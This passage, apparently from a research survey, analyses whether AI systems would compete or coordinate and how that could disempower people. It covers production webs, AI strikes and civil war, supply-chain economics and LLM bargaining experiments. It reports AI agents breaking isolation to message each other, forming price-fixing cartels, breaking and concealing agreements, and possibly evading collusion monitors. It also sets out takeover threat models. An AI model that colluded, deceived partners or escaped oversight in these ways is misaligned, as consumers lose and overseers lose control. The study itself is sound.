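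In the model, the outcome depends on whether AI systems improve in skill or in coordination. If they become more skilled but coordinate no better than the average person, the best AI firm still has only about seven copies, and many firms compete. If their coordination score passes 1, a single giant AI firm takes over a very large market. That firm would look much more like the single agent that Yudkowsky and Dai expect. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, competition among AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent such a takeover in practice.

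They judge current systems to be well below that threshold. They cite estimates that doubling the number of agents increases output by only about 40 to 60%, not counting the value of finishing sooner. They also cite 2025 research in which teams of LLM agents failed at 41 to 87% of tasks because they lost information in handovers, worked at cross purposes or checked results badly. Newer systems may do better, and these failures are weak evidence of rivalry because they can occur even when all the agents have the same goal. Copies of an AI system can also pass their complete working state to one another, which people cannot do.

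### Whether rivalry would protect people

Some people who expect rivalry find it reassuring because they hope that various AI systems would check one another, as the branches of the US government do. If one system came close to taking over, the others would have a reason to help people stop it, and then to stop the next one that tried.

But constitutional checks work only as long as officials can't easily collude, and AI systems may find it easier to collude than people do. They might exchange their internal representations of ideas instead of words, or agree on a contract within seconds. They could then treat one another fairly, under real checks, and still govern people without any. People would then be in a position similar to that of cats, which are good at getting people to feed them but have no part in the decision to spay them.

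Developers could try to prevent collusion by giving systems different objectives, no memory between tasks and only the information each one needs. These limits make the systems less convenient to use, and the separation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages.

Rival AI systems may not need to collude to displace people. Spain and England fought each other while both were conquering land in the Americas. *Organizing Intelligence* describes a peaceful version of this problem. In one scenario, AI systems score 4 for both coding and writing, and people won't work for less than it costs to run a copy. When the AI coordination score reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, and the number of coders and writers with jobs drops from twelve to zero. By the formula above, the best AI firm at that point has only about eleven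 copies. Many small AI firms could therefore displace all twelve people by competing, long before AI systems coordinated well enough to form one giant firm.

Defenders of the view reply that AI systems, unlike the colonists, would develop within the legal system of the people they live among. People might keep their property and many of their rights even if they became relatively powerless. War is also wasteful, and the weaker people are, the less AI systems would gain by defeating them. But even weak people could build new AI systems with different goals, which gives the existing ones a reason to restrain people. Groups with military power have also often seized or heavily taxed the property of those without it. People would be safer if AI systems needed the same laws for protection from one another and couldn't easily replace them with laws that excluded people.

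## The view that trade and shared institutions would join them by degrees

AI systems might also become united without ever agreeing to act as one. Each might buy from the quickest supplier or join a single strike for its own reasons, and such steps could add up to an economy or a government that nobody planned. On this view, they don't need to share goals or read each other's code. Some writers expect the process to begin in production, while others expect it to begin in politics.

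### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how production could join AI systems together in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His "production web" is a network of automated companies that supply one another and need no outside input.

The story begins with competing developers selling software assistants that study a firm's cash flow, work and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, which puts pressure on them to automate.

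Automated companies make deals faster than companies that wait for people, and they begin to trade with one another. Some produce materials, while others provide land, construction or power. A new kind of manufacturer uses robots and what these companies supply to build almost anything. Another company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software, so the network can now build, power and improve itself. Within a few years, most of its companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

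People are enjoying plenty of cheap goods, and nobody has plotted against them. But the companies have switched to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace the transactions. Antitrust law is little help, since it is based on harm to consumers. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended factories. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

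Critch argues that this outcome doesn't depend on which company does what. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can be at the front, and the group keeps going if one person wanders off. In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence.

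In the fastest version, automated organisations that broker deals come to dominate the economy within about a year. Three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they agree to divide the planet into three sectors, and each fortifies its own in case of a later war. AI systems in a production web could therefore trade, keep a treaty and still prepare to fight one another.

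### Whether well-aligned companies would change the outcome

Several commenters on the post objected that the story seems to need AI systems that serve their owners badly. An AI chief executive that did what its shareholders wanted would also automate, trade in the same network and produce just as efficiently. But it would then pay out the profits, or spend them on food and water if these ran short. Competition may force companies to produce, but it doesn't determine what their owners do with the proceeds.

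Companies that reinvest nearly everything would outgrow those that spend more on people, but perhaps only slowly. Suppose all companies earn the same return and most reinvest 99% of it, while one reinvests 95%. By the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, the exception has grown about 6,900-fold, so it has lost less than a third of its share of the economy.

Critch answered that human control is the part that slows companies down. At first, a company's AI chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The board finds this too slow, so it tells the system to check in less often, even if the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that they all stop loosening control in this way, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law can be an obstacle to one. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which the players are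 people and the AI systems are following instructions.

How much this matters depends on how much checking in slows a company's growth. If it cut growth from 50% to 30% a year, a company that started level with its rivals would be less than a quarter of their size after ten years. If it cut growth by a fraction of a percentage point, the boards could keep it going for a very long time.

The critics replied that a system which keeps its board content from day to day, while drifting from what the board really wants, is a standard example of misalignment. That part of the dispute is mostly about words. A more substantial objection is that a few governments have enough power to force a slowdown, and honest AI advisers would warn them that they were heading for extinction. Another reply to Critch's post points out that large companies don't always adopt the most efficient method, and that their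 customers may object. This could give governments more time, but wouldn't remove the pressure to automate.

The critics also asked why companies in the web would cooperate better than people do. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that sold them. Critch thought that the parts of each organisation devoted to production would find it easy to bargain, because their aim is simple, whereas people's values are hard to express. Two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, for instance, if both gained. But such ordinary bargaining between self-interested companies, though it could make them richer, gives them no particular reason to side with one another against people.

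People could lose out even without such bargains. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some machines tend to copy themselves faster than the rest, and nobody can perfectly tell the two kinds apart. In every stable outcome, the fast-copying ones spread until AI production serves only to make more AI and people consume nothing. This partly answers the critics, because a company whose managers served its owners faithfully could still use such machines by mistake.

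### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They argue that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. About 60% of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Governments need people's taxes, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. If AI systems did all this work, companies and governments could prosper while most people did badly.

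Some of the evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to tax their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can become less responsive to their people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them.

The paper also gives reasons to doubt that one institution could fix the problems in another. If a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would rely on a government that no longer depended on them. A country that restricted what AI systems could own or decide might fall behind countries that didn't.

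Companies, courts and ministries already deal with one another. AI systems that took over the work inside these organisations would inherit the connections between them. None of this requires the systems to seek power together, and they might not even have to invent ways of working together.

Critch has become more pessimistic about such a gradual loss of control. In 2021, he saw at least a 10% chance that competing societies would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out this century. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put the chance of extinction after a gradual handover at 50%. Both figures are personal judgements that nobody has a good way to test.

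It's also unclear whether the web would remain a network of separate companies. Hadfield and Koh point out that slow communication and people's dislike of work help limit the size of human firms, and that AI agents may have neither problem. In one model they discuss, the cost of keeping different skills in one firm gradually falls until the economy suddenly shifts from many specialised firms to a few very large ones. A period of gradual joining among AI systems might therefore end in a sudden one.

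Hadfield and Koh leave open how AI agents would pay and trust one another. No contract covers every situation, so human partners fill the gaps with shared norms, side payments and the prospect of future business. An AI agent trained only to serve as many customers as possible has no obvious use for a side payment unless some form of money or record-keeping connects the payment to its goal.

The law would also have to decide whom a supplier could sue. It could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that is liable for what the agent does, or it could make the agent a legal person, with assets of its own that a court could seize. Registration would keep people legally involved in the network, though they might be liable for actions they couldn't foresee. Legal personhood would make it easier for the network to operate without people.

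### From strikes to taxes

Goldstein answers the objection that AI systems couldn't fight humanity without a government of their own. He thinks they could build one gradually through a series of joint activities. Each activity needs something that the people who run the systems could try to withhold.

He begins with strikes at companies that employ AI workers. A strike is an assurance game, so the agents have to communicate or be confident that the others will reason as they do. They don't need money to live on during a strike, but they run only as long as somebody pays for the computers. Operators can also block their messages, erase their memories, retrain them or switch to another developer's model, whereas an employer of humans can dismiss strikers but can't alter their minds. A strike by AI systems would be most powerful if the company had no other model to use, or if rival models joined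 in.

AI systems might next pool their resources for something that benefits them all. Goldstein's example is research on AI capabilities. They would need their own money or computing time, and he suggests that digital banking and cryptocurrencies would let them pool it without a human government's help. Operators can limit what an agent spends and inspect its accounts, but banning all spending would make the agent much less useful to them.

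Even agents with money have a reason not to contribute. Suppose 100 agents can each put 1 unit into research, and every unit produces benefits worth 3, split equally among them. If all contribute, each gets back 3. But each agent gets only 0.03 back from its own unit, so it does better by letting the others pay. If the benefits were split unequally, an agent would pay regardless of what the others did only if it received more than a third of the total.

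Goldstein expects AI systems to then start making collective decisions, perhaps through online polls. Polls are easy to run, but someone has to decide which agents can vote and keep a reliable register of them, or the result will be easy to rig. Suppose ten companies run 100 agents each and an eleventh runs 2,000 copies of one agent. With one vote per agent, the eleventh company has two thirds of the votes, and it can get more by starting more copies.

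States took a long time to create such registers for people. According to Hadfield and Koh, the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its subjects as early as the fourth century BCE to make them easier to tax. In September 2025, nothing comparable existed for AI agents. People have their own reasons to want a register, such as knowing who is responsible when an agent breaks a contract, though they could refuse to build one. The same register could later help AI systems organise.

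A vote also binds nobody unless someone can punish those who ignore it. Goldstein suggests that AI systems could use cyberattacks as sanctions and fund police forces to protect themselves from rogue agents and people. Such forces might eventually grow strong enough to resist a small state. To prevent this, people could deny agents network access and dangerous software or, as long as people control the buildings, cut off the electricity. But agents that are good at cyberattacks may also be able to get around digital restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

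Taxes come last, and AI systems would have to back them with the threat of force. In the research example, if the police caught half of those who refused to pay, a fine of about 2 units would make paying the better choice. But the police need funds before they can collect anything, and each agent would rather the others paid for the first police force. Taxes also require trustworthy records of what each agent has. And unless agents have legal standing, the money belongs to their owners, who could notice it was missing.

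### AI corporations and civil war

Very large AI corporations could avoid several of these obstacles. Goldstein suggests that they might rival states if they controlled enough resources and consistently protected the interests of AI systems. A corporation can already own property, make contracts and go to court, so the AI systems running it wouldn't need legal standing of their own. In the research example, a corporation that expected more than a third of the benefit would also pay for the research alone.

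Shareholders could still replace a company's management, and governments could freeze its money or break it up. In Critch's story, people lose these powers in practice because they no longer understand the companies and can't live without them. A production web could therefore provide the wealth that AI systems would need for Goldstein's political steps.

Goldstein also argues that AI systems could go to war without a state. They might live inside existing countries with fewer rights than other residents, as some ethnic groups have, and fight a civil war. Even poorly coordinated systems might disrupt a government through guerrilla warfare. He is especially concerned about countries with weak institutions, where a victory could create an AI state. To rebel in this way, AI systems would need computers to run on, some communication and the means to do damage, but not elections, taxes or legal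 standing.

Withholding legal rights from AI systems would not prevent such a war, and might make it more likely. Goldstein thinks enslaving them would give them a powerful incentive to rebel. He suggests giving them property and contract rights, so that they trade with people and have more to lose from fighting. But they would also gain the money and legal standing they need to organise. To make organising harder, he proposes measures such as building AI systems on a wide range of designs and giving each a strong tie to an existing country. Different designs would be less of a barrier if the systems could talk to one another.

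### Whether AI systems would rely on existing property law

Property rights also support a more hopeful argument, similar to Robin Hanson's point about robots and the law. AI systems that trade with one another need to know who owns what. Writing new rules would be difficult, because each system would want rules that favoured it. Existing law is familiar to all of them, so they might keep it. If they then took people's property, each would have reason to fear losing its own to the others.

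Suppose five AI systems own 15 units each and people own 25. If the systems took everything from people and shared it equally, each would have 20. But if this led them to fight over one another's property, and the fighting destroyed more than 25 units, they would be worse off on average than if they had left people alone. If people owned only 5 units and the systems 19 each, fighting that destroyed more than 5 would leave the systems worse off. So the argument is stronger when people own little, as long as taking from people puts the systems' own property at risk.

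That condition may not hold. AI systems could adopt a rule that protects only property owned by AI systems, much as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on war Goldstein uses, argued that limits tend to last when they are simple and easy for all sides to recognise. A line between AI systems and people would be simple and easy to recognise.

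Human societies have also combined trade with property law that excludes many of the people living under it. Hadfield and Koh note that in ancient Athens, only citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce contracts. Only men with two Athenian parents could hold this kind of citizenship.

AI systems might also find human law too slow. In the first version of Critch's story, the companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, and they could stop using courts too. In the version where the banks automate, an institution that people created survives, but people are less involved in running it.

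Property law would do little for people who own almost nothing and live on their wages, even if AI systems kept it unchanged. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials without breaking any law. Large owners could lose their influence too. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

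## Whether linked supply chains make AI systems cooperate

In Critch's production web, automated companies supply one another and prosper together. But companies that depend on each other also have more reasons for conflict, because each can overcharge the other or withhold something the other can't get elsewhere. Economists have long studied both problems in firms run by people, and both remain when machines run the firms.

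### Separate mark-ups

Suppose one AI system makes a component at a cost of 20 per unit, and another sells it to customers without incurring any further cost. If the seller offers *Q* units, customers will pay *P* = 100 − *Q* for each.

A single firm that did both jobs would earn (80 − *Q*) × *Q*, which is highest when *Q* is 40. It would charge 60 and make a profit of 1,600.

If the firms are separate, the supplier first sets a wholesale price *w*, and the seller then buys the quantity that maximizes its profit, (100 − *w*)/2. The supplier therefore earns (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2, which is highest when *w* is 60. At that price the seller buys only 20 units and charges customers 80 per unit. The supplier earns 800 and the seller earns 400.

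The two firms together earn 400 less than the single firm would, and customers get half as many units at a higher price. This happens without either firm making a mistake, because each adds its own mark-up and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. Being more intelligent therefore wouldn't help them. Longer chains do worse, and adding a third firm in the middle with its own mark-up cuts sales to 10 units and combined profit to 700. The problem shrinks if several suppliers make the same component, because competition pushes the wholesale price down towards 20.

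The firms could also solve it with a contract under which the supplier sells at cost and charges a fixed fee. The seller would then sell 40 units and earn 1,600 before paying the fee, so any fee between 800 and 1,200 would leave both firms at least as well off as before. They would still have to agree on the fee, and a seller that knows more about its customers than the supplier does has a reason to understate demand.

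### Hold-up

The second problem arises before the firms have anything to sell. Suppose an AI system that runs a factory could spend 30 on machinery that fits only one customer's product, and the machinery would create 50 of value. The factory can't recover the money once it's spent, so the customer can then demand half of the 50. The factory would receive 25 and lose 5 overall. The AI system expects this and doesn't invest, so the two firms miss a joint gain of 20.

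The factory is vulnerable because it has only one possible partner. If another customer would pay 40 to use the machinery, the factory could insist on at least 40 and the investment would be worthwhile. Dependence on a single partner can therefore discourage the investments that two AI systems would need to make to work closely together. Systems that feared hold-up might prefer assets that anyone can use, such as ordinary computing time, and their supply chains would be less tightly linked than the production web suggests.

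### Which remedies AI systems would have

Contracts are one remedy for hold-up. If the customer commits in advance to paying 40, each side gains 10. Software could easily enforce such a contract for a standard part, but not for a product whose design will change.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* provides some evidence that AI agents invest when their pay depends on the result. In its simulated job market, LLM agents bid for work and could train new skills. They put more into improving their work when payment depended on its quality. However, a skill is useful to many employers, so these agents were less exposed to hold-up than the factory.

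Common ownership solves both problems. A single owner would compare the full 50 with the cost of 30 and invest, and would have no reason to add two mark-ups. Copies of one model that work for one company already have a common owner, though the company could recreate the problem by rewarding each department for its own profit. AI systems with different owners couldn't simply combine their businesses, because the owners would have to decide and antitrust authorities might object. If the systems themselves merged, they would have difficulty verifying each other's goals.

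Reputation can work without either. Suppose the customer has promised to pay 40 for each such investment in a series. It earns 10 each time it keeps its word. If it forces an even split instead, it earns 25 once and then nothing, because the factory stops investing. Keeping its word therefore earns the customer at least as much on average if the chance of another project is always at least 60%. This requires the factory to recognise the customer next time.

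Reputation may also matter less once a few agents dominate a market. In the simulated job market, a few agents took most of the work because each could do many jobs at once, which made inequality far more extreme than among human workers. Buyers with so few suppliers to choose from would find it hard to punish one that cheated, and those suppliers could charge higher mark-ups.

### Whether a superintelligence would trade at all

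These remedies help only if there is a gain from trade to protect. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that highly capable AI systems might contribute nothing to weaker ones, because neither side would have a lasting reason to buy from the other.

The model has a fixed amount of money. Each agent chooses what share of its money to spend on the other's products in every period. It spends the rest on its own products, and so keeps that money. The agents care only about their average benefit in the long run, after the money has settled into a stable pattern.

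For example, suppose A and B each start with 1 unit of money. An agent gets a benefit of 1 from a unit it spends on its own products and *v* from a unit it spends on the other's. The table shows the long-run benefit per period, with A's benefit first.

| | B buys from A | B buys only from itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys from B** | *v*, *v* | 0, 2 |
| **A buys only from itself** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

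If A stops buying while B carries on, all the money eventually ends up with A, which gets 2 from its own products. Trade can therefore last only if *v* is at least 2. The paper's central condition is that buying must at least double what each agent gets per unit of money. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *v* is 1.5 and an assurance game if *v* is 3, in which case both trading and not trading are stable.

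In a larger version, two "more powerful" AI agents share an economy with two "less capable" humans. Cai and colleagues assume that each AI agent gives any buyer more for its money than either human does. The AI agents then have no reason to buy from the humans. A human who bought from the AI agents would never earn the money back, so the humans don't buy from them either. The two groups don't trade in any equilibrium.

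This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose system A can make 10 parts or 10 designs in a day, while system B can make 1 part or 4 designs. If A trades 2 parts for 4 of B's designs, A gives up 2 parts instead of the 4 it would have lost by making the designs itself. B gets 2 parts for a day's work instead of the 1 it could have made.

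The contradiction comes from the paper's assumptions. In the model, a weak agent can't attract buyers by lowering its price, because a unit of money always buys the same amount of benefit from a given agent. In the example with parts and designs, by contrast, B sells its designs so cheaply that A does better to buy them than to make them. The model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of product, a distinction Cai and colleagues leave for future work.

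The doubling condition depends on another questionable assumption, that A gets twice the benefit from its own products when it ends up with both units of money. More money doesn't by itself give a system more machines or more time. The paper therefore gives little reason to expect capable AI systems to refuse useful trades. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the weaker side would earn enough to live on.

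An agent can do better by buying from a worse supplier if that supplier buys more from it in return. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a supplier whose products give it 9.8 units of value per unit of money and one whose products give it 1. The better supplier spends only 1% of its money on the agent's products, while the worse one spends half. The agent does slightly better by spending everything with the worse supplier, because it then ends up with about 27% of all the money instead of about 3%. If AI systems reasoned like this, they would favour suppliers that were also their customers, which could create trading groups that outsiders would find hard to enter.

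### Whether agents start trading on their own

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether economic relations arise when nobody gives the agents a market, a role or a strategy. They put six identical agents in each of 24 simulated worlds, using models from the GPT and DeepSeek families. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little more for each call to its model, and stopped running when it ran out. Each day brought three cybersecurity tasks worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could send messages, hold elections and transfer energy.

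In a separate world without tasks, the agents sent 83 messages but transferred nothing. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, which had tasks, they made 86 transfers, although two worlds had none. The transfers totaled about 135 units, compared with the 944 that the agents earned from tasks. Many were closer to emergency aid than to trade. In 34 cases, the recipient lacked the energy for the next day's charge, and the transfer covered it in 32 of them.

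The agents also made loans, and Zhang and Shang counted 20 loans across all 24 worlds on which the borrower paid something back within a day. Some agents traded votes for access to tasks. In one world, a candidate for leader promised another agent one of the three task slots in return for its support. The candidate won the election, gave the slots to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

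To test whether need drove the transfers, four more worlds kept the agents' energy balances but let agents continue after running out. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in the matching worlds where running out stopped them. The agents still competed for tasks and bargained over them.

So LLM agents can start helping and lending to one another without being told to, at least when they earn a scarce resource and need it to keep running. The evidence that cooperation requires productive work is much weaker, because it comes from a single world without tasks. The experiment also provides little evidence about supply chains, because identical agents with only one resource couldn't gain by specialising in different products and trading them.

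### Agents in the beer game

The beer distribution game, which researchers at MIT developed in the 1960s, is a closer test of a supply chain. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much beer to order or make. They pay for unsold stock and for late deliveries. Only the retailer sees how much customers order, the players can't talk to each other, and shipments typically take two weeks. When people play, a small rise in demand often causes much larger swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

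Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put an LLM agent in each role of a supply chain game for 30 games of 25 weeks and compared the results with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Without special help, agents running on GPT-5 mini had costs 33% below the students', and agents on Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, 77% below. Some earlier models had roughly double the students' costs. With limits on spending and better information, the best agents cut costs by up to 80%.

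Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. When the more advanced models also received five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, they did worse than with current demand alone. Data about stock levels often made the swings larger. But sharing stock levels among human players reduced the swings, without eliminating them, in a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue that *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated with LLMs.

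The agents were also unreliable. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644, even though the customers and instructions were the same every time. Qwen-3 4B averaged 1,585, with a worst game of 2,847. Orders varied little from game to game at the retailer and much more at the factory, and the variation grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues tried asking the model 10 or 100 times for each order and taking the most common answer, but this didn't help. They concluded that the agents lacked a sound ordering policy. Training the agents on the whole chain's costs did make them steadier.

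All four agents had the same aim, to keep the chain's total cost low, so the game tests coordination rather than cooperation. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents with different jobs but only a shared goal don't form a society, because only the system as a whole acts independently. The beer game therefore shows that a chain of AI agents can have problems even without a conflict of interest, but it didn't test agents working for different owners.

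Separate owners would probably find it harder to use the remedies that worked. Knowing a retailer's customer demand would help a supplier plan, but also help it work out how high a mark-up it could charge the retailer. A firm also might not want to train its agent to reduce everyone else's costs.

### Sellers that divide a market

AI systems could also cooperate with others at the same stage of a supply chain. When two competing sellers set one price together, customers usually pay more, whereas they pay less when a supplier and a seller do so.

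A 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, an influential early experiment with LLMs, used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to run the firms in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms sold the same two goods, and each firm could make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity. The agents couldn't communicate, but they could see past results and keep notes for themselves.

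If both firms compete in the standard way, each makes about 47 units of the good that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Prices are about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper good and limits output to 60 units, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. In all 10 runs that Lin and colleagues reported for these costs, the firms largely divided the market this way.

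But firms that divided the market didn't always charge the monopoly price. Each often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. By the formula above, that would put prices at 57.5, lower than under ordinary competition, and each firm would earn slightly less than by competing. So specialisation can be a sign of collusion, but it doesn't show that customers paid more.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied this market again with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran 90 games under each of three sets of rules and scored collusion by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive level.

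| Rules | Games with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules against collusion | 50% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% |
| Automatic monitoring and penalties | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini's average collusion score was higher with the ban than without it. Under the third set of rules, a program checked public market data for suspicious patterns. It first warned a firm, then fined it, and could suspend it from the market. Fines rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit. Over the 90 games, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

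The penalties are based on the theory that the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, must at least equal the gain from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' numbers, perfect market division gains each firm about 356 per round. If the program caught the collusion half the time, the penalty would have to be at least 711. On a profit of 1,800, the lowest fine would take only 630, but the next level, 75%, would take 1,350, which is enough.

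The drop in collusion was large and appeared in all six pairings of models. But the program checked for the same features that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion. Agents might learn to stay just below its thresholds or collude in ways it doesn't track. Total profits also fell, perhaps partly because of the fines themselves.

Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which weakens the hope that using models from several developers would prevent collusion. Both firms could see from the market results that dividing the goods benefited them, so they didn't need to share weights or read each other's code.

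### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench is a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety company, in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there. The website Claude World, a less reliable source, says that Opus 4.6 recruited three other models and that they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Later that year, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a contest among Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, in which only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels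 in 9 of 12 runs.

Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in a July 2026 test that showed how easily such deals can fail. In one case, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

If the three sellers all charge $2.15 and share customers equally, each earns about 22 cents per customer, averaged over all customers. If one seller charges $2.14 and every customer chooses the cheapest machine, that seller earns 64 cents per customer. Cheating therefore nearly triples its profit until the others respond, so a price agreement is worth keeping only if they will respond quickly enough.

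Breaking agreements didn't stop Opus 5 from doing well in a simulated vending competition. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised TechCrunch's report, lists 11 broken agreements for Opus 5, 2 for Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 once abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It may have earned more because it ran its business better, not because it broke agreements, but any reputation it acquired didn't keep it from finishing first.

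These reports come from simulations with only a few agents, and much of the detail is second-hand. The models may also have behaved differently because they recognised that they were in a game. Still, the reports suggest that current models can form a cartel, and that its agreements may be no more reliable than the models that make them.

Some of the agents also tried to use supply to control their competitors. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supply so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 5 started a wholesale business without being told to and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A supplier that controls its customers' prices could remove the second mark-up and lower prices, as in the component example. Here, though, the supplier also competed with its customers, so it had a reason to keep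 their prices high.

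## Whether unequal AI systems could strike a bargain and keep it

An AI system that supplies its rivals can demand better terms if they have nowhere else to buy. More generally, the side that would do better without a deal is in a stronger position to negotiate. A weaker system may still gain by accepting a small share. But if the stronger side expects to grow even stronger, the weaker side has little reason to trust the terms and may even do better to attack first.

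### How they would divide a gain

Both sides prefer any deal in the bargaining range to no deal, but the range alone doesn't determine which deal they would choose. In 1950 John Nash proposed the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal, now called the Nash bargaining solution.

Suppose A and B can earn 100 by working together, while A would earn 40 alone and B would earn 10. If A gets *x* from the deal, A gains *x* − 40 and B gains (100 − *x*) − 10. The Nash solution therefore maximises

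(*x* − 40)(90 − *x*),

which is highest when *x* is 65. A gets 65 and B gets 35, so each gains 25. Now suppose A finds another partner and could earn 60 without B. The best *x* rises to 75, and B's share falls to 25, although neither side contributes any more to the joint work than before.

Greater capability can also help A by making the joint work more valuable, but B then gains just as much. If the total rose from 100 to 120 while A could still earn only 40 alone, A would get 75 and B would get 45. A gets more than B here only because it could earn more without the deal. If A did nine tenths of the work but neither side could earn anything alone, the Nash solution would still divide the 100 equally.

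Nash showed that only his bargaining rule meets four conditions. The sides leave no possible gain unused, and they gain equally if their positions are identical. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome, and neither does changing the units in which each side measures its goal. This last condition avoids the dispute over scales that complicates merger weights. But AI systems don't have to accept Nash's conditions.

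The economist Ariel Rubinstein later modelled bargaining as a series of alternating offers. In his model, the side that loses less by waiting gets more, because it can more easily turn down a poor offer.

### What happens when unequal models negotiate

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested LLM agents in this kind of bargaining. A buyer who privately knew how well a product would sell negotiated a supply contract with a seller for up to ten rounds. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the two sides agreed 98.9% of the time. They took about three rounds on average, while perfectly rational agents would have needed one or two.

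When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the stronger model took about 65% of the gain as seller and 52% as buyer. As seller, it held out longer than the smaller model did. But strength was a poor predictor of a model's share when the models came from different developers. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the experiment, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

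Patience mattered more than either capability or developer. Liang and Xu told the agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side with every round of delay. With copies of one model on both sides, buyers got about 71% of the gain when delay hurt sellers much more, and about 40% when it hurt buyers much more. These splits were more equal than the roughly 91% and 13% that theory predicted, so a system in a weak position might do better than expected. Because patience was a number in the prompt, an owner could strengthen an agent's position by changing its instructions.

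Weaker models also accepted some deals they should have refused. In the least capable group, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract on which one side expected to lose money, compared with none among the most capable models. A system that later noticed such a mistake would have a good reason to break the contract.

This experiment didn't test Nash's main prediction, because neither side had anything to fall back on if talks failed. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied the alternatives in *LLM Rationalis?*. Four small OpenAI models negotiated over a house that the seller valued at $225,000 and the buyer at $235,000. The Nash solution is $230,000. Human negotiators typically settled at that price, while the models typically settled below it. When the instructions gave one side a better alternative and more time, prices didn't reliably move in that side's favour. GPT-4.1-nano's median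 price was $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer had the advantage.

Those models are small and now old, but *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) later found a related weakness. Its agents often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but they didn't reliably use this to trade one concession for another.

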